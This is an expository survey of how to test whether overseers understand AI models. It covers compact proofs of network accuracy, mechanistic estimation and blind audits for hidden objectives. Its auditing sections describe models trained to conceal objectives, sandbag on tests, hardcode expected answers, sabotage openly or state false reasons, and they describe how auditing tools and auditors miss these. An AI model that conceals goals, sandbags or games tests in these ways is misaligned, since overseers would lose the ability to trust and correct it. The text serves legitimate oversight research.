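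The examiner could recruit twelve programmers and randomly choose six to receive the overseer's explanation, while the other six receive an equally long explanation of a different model that does the same task. Every copy has the same size limit, and no programmer may train a network, see the original or use an AI assistant. The examiner then ranks the twelve copies by how closely they match the original on new inputs, half of which the original gets wrong.

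If the overseer's explanation made no difference, every way of dividing the copies into two groups of six would be equally likely. There are 924 ways, so her six builders would have a 1/924 chance, or about 0.1%, of taking the top six places. If the result were less clear-cut, the examiner would need more builders. The examiner should also choose a component that does something unusual, because if it uses a textbook algorithm, programmers in both groups will think of it.

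If each programmer works for eight hours at $100 an hour, their wages come to

12 × 8 × $100 = $9,600,

without counting the examiner's time or the months it may take to find an explanation in the first place. By comparison, Mehta and colleagues spent $60 on having Opus 5.5 rebuild the networks for all 17 tasks. It would make sense to try the explanation on AI builders first and correct any obvious gaps, as long as the overseer does the correcting.

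For a large model, the builders would make only a small component, which the examiner puts in place of the original while the rest of the model runs as usual. The builders also need to know what numbers the component receives and what numbers later layers take from it. The best candidates do something regular, such as continuing a repeated pattern, copying a name to the output, or detecting the same shape at many angles. Components that store facts are poor candidates, because a short text might explain how a model looks up a city's state but can't list all the cities. The examiner would have to give both groups the list and test only the lookup.

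Nobody could test a whole model this way. A model with one billion weights, which is small by current standards, is as large as 20,000 curve circuits. At $9,600 each, the wages would total $192 million, even if someone had already explained every part. An overseer who claims to understand many components can instead list them before the test and let the examiner pick a few at random.

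## Bounding the model's accuracy without running it

The tests so far involve running the target model or a copy of it, so their results depend on which inputs the examiner chose. A capable model may also behave differently when an input looks like a test. An overseer who knows how the model works could avoid both problems by using its weights to deduce a fact about its performance on every input. Engineers similarly use a bridge's plans to calculate how much load it can bear.

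Suppose the overseer of the sentiment classifier can prove from its weights that its final score always equals her sum *S* plus a remainder between −1.5 and 1.5. When *S* is at least 2 or at most −2, the remainder is too small to change the sign, so the classifier must give the label that the negation claim predicts. If 70% of the sentences in her claim's scope have such sums, she has proved at least 70% agreement without running the classifier. But if the classifier doesn't reverse "terrible" after "not", it scores "The plot was not terrible" at −3 instead of the claim's +3, a remainder of −6. A remainder that large could change the label of almost any sentence, so she can prove almost no agreement.

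### Three proofs about the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on a task with an exact right answer. They trained 151 small transformers, each with about 8,300 weights and a different random starting point, to output the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of all possible lists.

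The researchers analyzed one network in detail and then confirmed that the others work the same way. The network's single attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, almost regardless of their order, and copies them to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If a list contains 40, 39 and two much smaller numbers, 40 therefore gets 3.4/(3.4 + 1), or about 77%, of the attention, and the network outputs 40.

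Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program *C* takes a network's weights and returns a number *b*. The argument shows that for any network of this design,

*C*(weights) = *b* ≤ the network's true accuracy.

Gross and colleagues wrote the arguments by hand and had a computer run the programs. An examiner has to check each argument only once and can then run its program on all 151 networks. If she doesn't trust a handwritten argument, someone can translate it for a proof assistant, software that checks every step.

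They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, since the argument is short in comparison. They measure its tightness by dividing *b* by the true accuracy. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work, but that bound is useless. A brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists. Its bound equals the true accuracy, but the proof takes about 140 trillion operations and doesn't require understanding the network.

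A shorter proof uses the fact that the head blends the numbers it reads. For the list 10, 25, 50, 30, the researchers proved that the network must be right if it is right on certain simpler lists. These keep 50 as the largest number and 30 as the last, and fill the remaining places with 50 and copies of one other number from the list. Roughly, a mixture of 10 and 25 can't hurt accuracy more than the worse of the two alone. The program also assumes the least favourable order. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

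The shortest proofs use more of the explanation. The head gives little weight to numbers far below the largest, so the program assumes that whichever of them would do the most harm is present, instead of checking each one separately.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% | about 1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.31% | about 16,000 |
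| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | about 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, without a trick described below | 2 million | 34.9% | about 8,000 |

The last column estimates how many numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully if the explanation were right. With brute force, they would have to look up all 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million lists.

Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds and left fewer dimensions unexplained. Another comparison used proofs of the same length on different networks. These proofs assume that attention scores depend only on the size of each number, and networks that fit this assumption more closely tended to have higher guarantees. In the clearest case, closeness of fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in the guarantees. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one task and one small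 network design.

Understanding the model becomes more useful as inputs get longer. For lists of twenty numbers, testing every input would take about 10²¹ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average.

### The unexplained remainder

A proof has to treat whatever an explanation leaves out as if it lowered the model's accuracy as much as possible. Causal scrubbing is more lenient because it replaces those parts with values from random inputs.

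The worst case assumed in a bound can be much worse than anything the network does. In an invented example, the right answer's lead over its closest rival is the sum of two parts that both depend on the largest number in the list. The parts are 5 and 1 when that number is 20, and 1 and 5 when it is 50, so the lead is 6 either way. A program that saves time by finding the minimum of each part separately gets a lead of 1 + 1 = 2, which never occurs. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by moving the average effect of the shared number from one part into the other before taking the minimums. Without this step, the guaranteed accuracy falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

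Errors can also build up from one step of a calculation to the next. If each of ten steps could be off by 10%, the result could be up to 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times the right value. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, the result would typically be off by only about 30%. To use that smaller figure in a proof, someone has to show why the errors cancel. In the trained networks, the attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights. When the researchers simplified each table separately and assumed the small errors combined in the worst possible way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude above the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

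A true explanation may give no useful bound. One of the proofs simplifies the route by which the last number bypasses the attention head. With a standard method of bounding the error, the proof guaranteed only 0.0003% accuracy, or about 57 of the 16.8 million lists. With a better method, the same simplification gave 63.3%. An examiner who saw only the first result might have rejected a good explanation.

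Gross and colleagues argue that the challenges in proofs are challenges in understanding networks. On this view, an overseer who can't say why the errors cancel hasn't finished explaining the model. That's a fair reply when a reason exists and she hasn't found it. But they also speculate that in many cases no short reason exists that people could understand, and then the test requires an explanation nobody can give.

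Researchers have since obtained useful bounds for networks that do modular addition and more general group operations, such as combining rotations. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), more detailed explanations gave better bounds for these networks too. The paper extends the approach to crosscoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and can learn one dictionary for several layers. It identifies the main obstacle to larger models as the difficulty of writing the proofs, which people have so far done by hand.

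### Estimates that compete with sampling

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could estimate what typically happens instead of guarding against the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their project, works on estimates of this kind. ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the network's structure and doesn't assume that a sample of outputs is representative.

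A single neuron shows the difference. If its input *z* follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it turns negative numbers into zero, its average output is exactly

1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

Someone who didn't know the formula would need about 3,400 random inputs to estimate this average with a typical error of 0.01. In a whole network, the formula works only for the first layer, because the inputs to later layers are correlated and no longer follow a bell curve. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents methods that carry an approximate description of the activations from layer to layer. The description includes the activations' averages, how much they vary, how they vary together and, in the versions that need more compute, how far they depart from a bell curve.

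The tests used simple networks with random weights and 256 neurons per layer. With the same amount of computation, the best estimates beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for networks with two hidden layers, and by a factor of 10 to 100 for networks with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

The advantage was greatest for rare events. One version estimated the probability of events as rare as 1 in 570,000 to within 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. That many random runs would almost certainly include no such event.

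ARC wants to use such estimates to find out how often a model would do something catastrophic. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply the three to get 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

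ARC conjectures that something like this is always possible. Averaging the outputs of *N* random runs estimates a network's mean output with an expected squared error of *V*/*N*, where *V* is the variance of the outputs. According to ARC's "matching sampling principle", a mechanistic method given a suitable explanation of the network can achieve an error no larger than this in no more time than the *N* runs take. To rule out explanations that just contain the answer, ARC requires the method to do well on average over randomly chosen questions about the network.

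The principle is still a conjecture, and random networks are a favourable case because training hasn't given them any structure. Wu and colleagues leave trained networks as a key open problem, and expect that solving it will require a record of the training.

### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

Trained networks are hard to explain even when they are tiny. *AlgZoo* describes a collection of tiny networks that ARC released in January 2026. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights and perform simple tasks from four families. ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a list one number at a time and give the position of the second-largest number.

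| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | What ARC has explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 1 error in 13,000 | Everything, by its own standard |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less everything, with an estimate roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Some of the neurons, with no estimate that matches sampling |

With two numbers, the second-largest is just the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version of the smallest network by hand, in which the two positions get the scores

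*x*₁ − *x*₀ and *x*₀ − *x*₁.

For the list 3, 5 the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position. The trained network does nearly the same, but for some lists it gives the two numbers weights that differ by about 1 part in 2¹¹, so it can go wrong only when the numbers are almost equal. ARC deduced an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

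ARC also asks whether an explanation leaves any of the network's success to luck. It measures that luck as surprise, counted in bits, where one bit is a yes-or-no check that could equally have gone the other way. For the smallest network, checking the signs and sizes of the weights added 14 bits, comparing coefficients added 4, and finding two pairs of coefficients equal to within 1 part in 2¹¹ added 22. The total of 40 bits plausibly matches how much selection the training had to do, so ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. An explanation that needed far more bits would leave much of the network's success to coincidence.

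In the 432-weight network, ARC worked out roughly what 5 of the 16 neurons do. One tracks the largest number before the latest one, and others use the largest number with one position left out. ARC used this understanding to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the original. The handmade network is therefore not a faithful copy, and ARC couldn't match most of the original's neurons to those in its own version. It also couldn't bound the errors in its approximations, the same difficulty that Gross and colleagues met.

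Outsiders worked on the problem in a comment thread, *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*. One commenter found a formula that closely fits the activations of four neurons, but called it far from a complete explanation. Another described how the network keeps track of positions. Someone replied that he should turn this description into an estimate of the network's accuracy by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. In many interpretability papers, the observed correlations would have counted as evidence.

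An overseer who only wants to know this network's accuracy should run it on random lists. With 10,000 lists, the estimate is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match that precision without sampling.

### Whether a bound shows that a person understands

A proof works even if the overseer got her explanation from the target model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the proof's program as a verifier that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. If the verifier is sound, a false explanation may lower the bound or lengthen the calculation, but however persuasive it is, it can't raise the bound above the model's actual accuracy.

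ARC's estimates lack this protection. Its method may have to rely on the explanation, and ARC doesn't require the method to check whether the explanation is true. ARC defends this by saying that it wants the explanation to come from an algorithm that follows the whole training process, and that the result should be accurate on average over training runs. An overseer would then have to trust that algorithm, and shouldn't accept an explanation from the target model instead.

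A sound proof covers only what its theorem states. If the theorem guarantees 95.31% accuracy, the network could still be wrong on up to about 787,000 of the 16.8 million lists. The theorem also needs exact definitions of the inputs and the right answer. The sentiment classifier's overseer could try to prove that the classifier agrees with her formula, but not that it labels film reviews correctly, because nobody has defined a positive review mathematically.

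A more basic objection is that a machine could find a short, tight proof that nobody understands. Gross and colleagues count operations performed by a computer, which can do two million of them quickly, but that is far too many for a person to follow. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) treats an explanation's complexity as depending partly on who interprets it, so no single measure of length can show how hard an explanation is for a particular overseer to understand.

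Some proponents accept this because they have another purpose. ARC says that it is not seeking human understanding, and that its explanations may be as large and incomprehensible as the networks themselves. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), a set of slides by Gross's team, presents formal proofs as one way for people to trust explanations that an AI system finds automatically. People don't need to be able to follow the proofs for that purpose. Gross and colleagues also think short proofs can teach people something. One of their proofs works almost as well when it replaces part of the network with an average, which shows that this part barely depends on the last number in the list. But they admit that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

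The examiner therefore still has to question the overseer closed-book. The examiner could ask what would happen to the guarantee if raising a number by 1 only doubled its weight. In the actual networks, 40 gets 53% of the attention even when the other three numbers are all 39. With doubling, it would get only 40%. An overseer who understands the proof should predict that lists of nearly equal numbers would lose their guarantee first, while someone who had only run the program would have to run it again to find out.

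No proof or estimate of this kind comes close to covering a large language model. Gross and colleagues reply that they chose the simplest setting in which to test whether formal reasoning could beat brute force, and that scaling up depends largely on whether interpretability scales. ARC argues that understanding a few hundred weights will probably have to become easy before anyone can fully understand a model with billions. For now, an examiner can reasonably ask for a bound on a small component with an exactly defined task, but every overseer would fail if asked for one on a whole language model.

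## Blind tests of what interpretability tools add

Nobody can yet prove much about a large language model, so its overseer has to rely on interpretability tools. Even a tool that passes every check on random networks may reveal nothing she couldn't have learned by chatting with the model. Researchers measure what a tool adds with a blind audit. One group trains a model to have a hidden property, such as a habit of flattering people. Auditors who don't know the property then investigate the model, and examiners compare their answer with what the first group planted. The tool's uplift is the difference in success rates between auditors who have the tool and auditors who don't.

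With an ordinary model, the overseer has to judge whether she has found what matters. She might see a feature labelled "flattery", get a few flattering replies and stop looking, and nobody could show her that the serious problem was somewhere else. In a blind audit, the answer is settled before she starts, so her score doesn't depend on how convincing she finds her own explanation.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

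Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a blind audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They had trained a language model to conceal its objective, which was to get high scores from reward models, the models that rate outputs during RLHF. Three of the four blinded teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

Teams used several techniques, including looking at which features of a sparse autoencoder were active. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits this technique with helping to identify the objective. In another technique from the same study, which doesn't involve activations, the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This can work because a model that has learned to keep a secret as an assistant may still reveal it when writing as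 somebody else.

The result shows that people can find a concealed objective, but we can't tell from three successes out of four how much any one tool contributed. The audit also included no harmless models to test for false alarms, so a team that assumed the model was hiding something would have been right that it was. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set out to fill this gap in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*.

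People also can't audit the same model again with a different tool once they know the answer, so researchers have started using AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

### Which tools helped an auditing agent

AuditBench consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then used one of two further kinds of training to stop the model from revealing the behaviour when asked, so there are four models for each behaviour.

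The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it listed ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them matched. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
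|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| The model writing the user's turn, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forced opening words for the model's reply, chosen by a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automatic testing program | 30.9% |
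| Activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. They didn't help when the agent had to write the prompts itself, so the benefit seems to come from the helper, which tried many varied prompts at once.

The five tools that use activations helped on some models and hurt on others. With the weaker concealment training, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models trained on documents, but the rate stayed at about 34% for models trained on conversations. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points for one kind of model and 3.8 for the other. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall on any kind of model.

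Interpretability tools made a large difference in one case. A document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever someone brought up specific legislation. The agent found this in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance, asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a verbalizer that answers questions about activations. Two of the prompting tools each led to success in 15 runs.

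### When a tool finds the evidence and the auditor doesn't

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that produced accurate evidence when tested alone often failed to help the agent, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tools it had. For example, the agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper.

Other tools distracted the agent. When researchers pushed a model's activations towards honesty, the model often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and missed behaviours that ordinary conversation would have revealed.

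One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder pointed to a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is very close to the answer. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never tried a problem with test cases. An examiner who checked only the autoencoder's output would have been impressed. An overseer with a dashboard full of correct labels could easily fail to follow up on them too, so testing the tool alone can't show that it helps her.

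The scoring has two weaknesses. It allows ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones, which is generous, since an overseer who reported nine imaginary problems along with a real one would waste a lot of people's time. It also gives no credit to an auditor who correctly identifies a habit the original Llama model already had.

### The same behaviour planted in different ways

How researchers plant a behaviour in a model affects agents' success rate about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded on 51.3% of runs with AuditBench's easiest type of model and 22.2% with its hardest. On the hardest type, which had learned the behaviour from conversations and had the stronger concealment training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

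These models may also have differed in how strongly they displayed the behaviour, which would make some easier to audit. Szablewski and colleagues largely avoided this problem. They planted harmless habits, such as preferring Italian food or bringing up submarines in military discussions, in small models with about a billion weights. They used seven training methods for each habit and adjusted the training until nearly all versions displayed it about equally often.

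The habit was still much easier to find with the tools in some versions than in others. Versions where the researchers worked the habit into the model's original training data were usually among the hardest, and these are the closest to how a habit might arise in practice. An investigator using an activation oracle found the right habit in only 10.8% of attempts on these versions.

The researchers also trained new models on the outputs of the ones with planted habits. The new models showed the same habits about as often, but the activation oracle's success rate fell from 41.1% to 16.3%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the texts used to plant a habit have an unnatural style, which makes the habit easier to spot. A model that learns the habit from another model's ordinary replies doesn't pick up that style.

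The effect of the training method is hard to correct for, because the ranking of methods changed with the habit, the tool and the underlying model. Mixing in unrelated training text, the obvious remedy, was unreliable. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, it made the habit harder to find in two, made it easier to find in two, and made little difference in four. Shuffling the order of the training data hardly mattered, so the differences are probably not just noise.

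These models are tiny by current standards, and a preference for pasta doesn't involve deceiving anyone. But the study suggests it is risky to rely on success with models whose behaviour was planted in one way, particularly when the overseer's own model acquired its behaviour in another.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested tools on behaviour that arose in ordinary training. They built a procedure called CHIVE to find such behaviour and work out what causes it:

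1. A target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. An investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in some 10 to 15 different ways and collects 30 new answers to each version.
4. A separate judge checks whether these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script. The script contained a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min", that computes

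`Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`.

randomNum(10, 2) picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma claimed that it lay between 2 and 9. It misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b". With "upper" and "lower", the error rate was about 57%. When the investigator showed Gemma the function without the rest of the script, the rate stayed high, at 93%. The parameter names apparently misled the model, and the surrounding code had little effect.

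Karvonen and colleagues don't treat the investigator's explanation as the correct answer, since it may be partly wrong. They use the measured effects of the edits instead. Each test item is a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they leave out everything in between. Renaming the parameters changed the rate by

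|1/30 − 26/30| = 25/30,

or 83 points, so that claim is true. The gap between the thresholds makes the labels more reliable. When a behaviour occurs about half the time, the difference between two rates measured on 30 answers each is typically off by about 13 points through chance alone.

A predictor, also a language model, then reads the original conversation and estimates how likely each claim is to be true. In the comparison conditions, it can also call one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (which describes activations in English) or a sparse autoencoder. This is in effect a test of counterfactual simulatability, with the tool's output as the explanation.

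The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
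| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two lowered Gemini's considerably. The tools also didn't help Opus predict a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of tool calls and the amount of text each call returned, and had another AI model spend a night improving the prompts, but the tools still didn't help.

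They also tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model on the same records of how edits had changed Qwen's behaviour. The two predicted Qwen equally well, and the result was the same when the test was repeated with Llama as the target. So the study found no evidence that a model has special knowledge of why it behaves as it does, though the researchers mention another study that found such an advantage in a narrower setting.

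A visible chain of thought can also give the wrong cause. Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its chain of thought attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 answers.

### Descriptions without causes

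The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to say that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, and these changes roughly cancelled out.

Karvonen and colleagues think the main problem is that the descriptions almost never state what causes what. They examined 479 true claims, where an edit had changed the behaviour, and found a description that explicitly connected the two for only 3 of them (0.6%). Checking the description of every word in the conversation raised the figure to only 1.2%, so the predictor hadn't just looked in the wrong places.

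Weaker hints were common. At least one description supported the claim in 47% of cases where the claim was true and 30% of cases where it was false. Adding these hints to predictions made from the conversation alone improved the score by 0.001, so the hints mostly repeated what a reader could already see in the conversation.

Some descriptions were misleading. In one conversation, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about listing famous streamers, and xQc is one. The predictor concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter, but Gemma stopped looking up that channel when the investigator changed it. Without the descriptions, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

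Karvonen and colleagues also question how much such descriptions help in generating hypotheses. They took four case studies from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, including the Russian reply to an English-speaking user and the planned rhyme. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. The autoencoder's suggested cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases is a small sample, and an auditor searching thousands of conversations for something odd may still benefit from a tool. But an overseer who already has a strange answer to explain should probably write down her own guesses before using one.

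### Why planted and natural behaviour give different results

Karvonen and colleagues say that the same kinds of tools clearly helped in earlier audits. That is a generous reading of AuditBench, where the gains were modest and limited to one type of model. The difference still needs explaining, because an activation oracle that led to success in 14 of 16 AuditBench runs did not help in CHIVE.

One likely reason is that planted behaviour leaves unusual traces. For example, a model trained to keep a secret word may represent that word at the start of its reply even though it doesn't appear in the conversation. An auditor can find the secret by looking for a concept that doesn't belong. No concept is out of place with randomNum, because the names "max" and "min" are in the prompt and the wrong range is in the answer. The auditor needs to know whether the names caused the error.

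CHIVE also allowed predictors to read the model's internals but not to change them or try new prompts. Karvonen and colleagues had a good reason, since a predictor that could edit the prompt could run the experiment whose result it had to predict. But the rule excluded activation patching and other interventions, which provide the best evidence about causes. It also prevented predictors from following up leads. In AuditBench, by contrast, the features about AI governance were useful because the agent could then ask the model about AI policy.

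*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on which of these reasons matters more. The researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of ten listed facts. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and predicted its other decisions. In some conditions, the agent also saw a tool's output for the same ten. As in CHIVE, the agent could only read what it was given. The researchers had planted the behaviour, but every prompt contained all ten facts, so no concept would have looked out of place.

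Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and a tool that turns intermediate activations into words gave no reliable benefit, but methods based on gradients helped. A gradient estimates how much the output would change if part of the input changed very slightly, so it measures influence without anyone intervening. When models gave no reasons for their decisions, the best of these methods raised accuracy from 75.0% to 79.7%. It seems that planting a behaviour doesn't make it easy to find if the evidence is an ordinary part of the prompt, and that reading internals can help if the tool measures influence. Karvonen and colleagues tested no gradient methods, so it is still unknown whether such methods would help with natural behaviour.

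The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites CHIVE as showing that current tools such as activation oracles give auditing agents no clear gains. That conclusion fits the kind of question asked in CHIVE, but it is too broad to apply to all audits.

### Making an audit fair

A fair audit needs a control group that lacks the tool but is otherwise treated the same, with equal time and freedom to question the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues trained models to state their true reasons, and an agent that read those reasons predicted 81.8% of decisions, more than it did with any interpretability tool. If only the auditors with a tool could question such a model, the tool could get credit for what the model told them. When the models had learned to give false reasons, reading those reasons lowered the agent's accuracy from 75.0% to 73.1%.

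The audit also needs models with nothing planted in them. Taylor and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, gave a team of three or four people five models. Two were sandbagging (performing below their real ability on some tests), and three were harmless but had odd habits. To win, the auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, and at most 50% confident that any harmless model was.

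After 160 person-hours, the team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It had missed one sandbagger and wrongly labeled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. Probes that read the activations indicated deception in a sandbagger, but they also raised false alarms, and the team couldn't tell which results to trust. In another 80 person-hours, when the team could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from flipping a coin.

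If the examiners had counted only the sandbaggers that the team caught, accusing every model would have been a winning strategy. They can prevent this by subtracting the false alarm rate:

score = (share of planted models flagged) − (share of clean models flagged).

Suppose auditors with a tool flag 9 of 10 planted models and 6 of 10 clean ones, while auditors without it flag 7 planted models and 1 clean one. The tool group found more planted models, but subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate gives it a score of 0.3, compared with 0.6 for the other group.

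Auditors do much better when a model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an auditing agent worked together to examine five models. They identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and flagged neither of the harmless ones. Coin flips would get all five right about once in 32 attempts, so this perfect result is only moderate evidence. Taylor and colleagues likewise say they can't estimate detection rates from ten models and one team.

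The auditors should include people, because the overseer is a person. AuditBench, *Pando* and CHIVE all used language models as auditors. A person might notice the hint about programming tests that the agent missed, or might trust a misleading description that an agent would have ignored. Examiners could randomly assign people to work with or without the tool, and give some of them output from an unrelated model to see whether any official-looking display has the same effect. Szablewski and colleagues would add that the planted models should come from several training methods and display the behaviour equally often.

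### Finding a property without understanding the model

Suppose an examiner makes twenty copies of the sentiment classifier and trains ten of them to ignore the word "never". An auditor could probably identify all ten in an afternoon by trying a few sentences on each copy. She still wouldn't know whether the classifier has a general way of reversing sentiment or has learned phrases one by one. Conversely, an overseer who knew exactly how the classifier handles negation could miss a planted behavior triggered only by an actor's name.

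Success in an audit is therefore evidence only that the auditor can find this kind of property in this kind of model. To test whether she understands what she found, the examiner can ask her to predict, closed-book, when the behaviour will appear and what would stop it.

*Pando* measured how well the same agents could name the facts a model's rule used and predict the model's decisions. For rules that used four facts, the best gradient method raised the agent's score for naming the right facts from 34.0% to 56.7%. The agent's accuracy at predicting decisions rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%, when guessing would score about 50%, so it still couldn't work out the rule.

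## When AI agents do the interpreting for the overseer

Most of the tests so far deal with explanations short enough to keep in mind. An explanation of a whole language model would be far longer. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons. An overseer who spent ten seconds reading each neuron's label would need about 850 hours, and current models have millions of neurons. Researchers therefore have AI agents examine the neurons and write the labels, and people read a summary.

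An overseer who has only read the agents' summary is relying on one model's account of another. Even if the summary is entirely correct, she may not understand the model, just as a child who is told that faulty wiring caused a fire may not understand how it did. An examiner has to check both whether the agents' labels are correct and what the overseer can do with them.

### The neuron for cats and cars

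Nick Cammarata makes the most optimistic case for working this way in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published on 15 October 2026. He calls it a working hypothesis. It challenges superposition, the idea that a network short of neurons will store unrelated things in the same neuron because they rarely occur together. If superposition is right, researchers have to untangle the network with a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, before they can study it. Cammarata helped to propose superposition and now thinks it was mostly a misreading. If he is right, the overseer doesn't need the second model, which is one of the tools that might mislead her.

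His best-known example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020 he and his colleagues presented it as a mixture of unrelated concepts. He now believes it detects V shapes. It also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. After studying the model for thousands of hours, he noticed the pattern in about five seconds.

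People can usually find something that two kinds of picture have in common, so an examiner should test the new label on pictures that fit either the new label or the old one, but not both.

| Picture | Prediction of "cats and cars" | Prediction of "V shapes" |
|---|---|---|
| Front of a car, seen at an angle | Active | Active |
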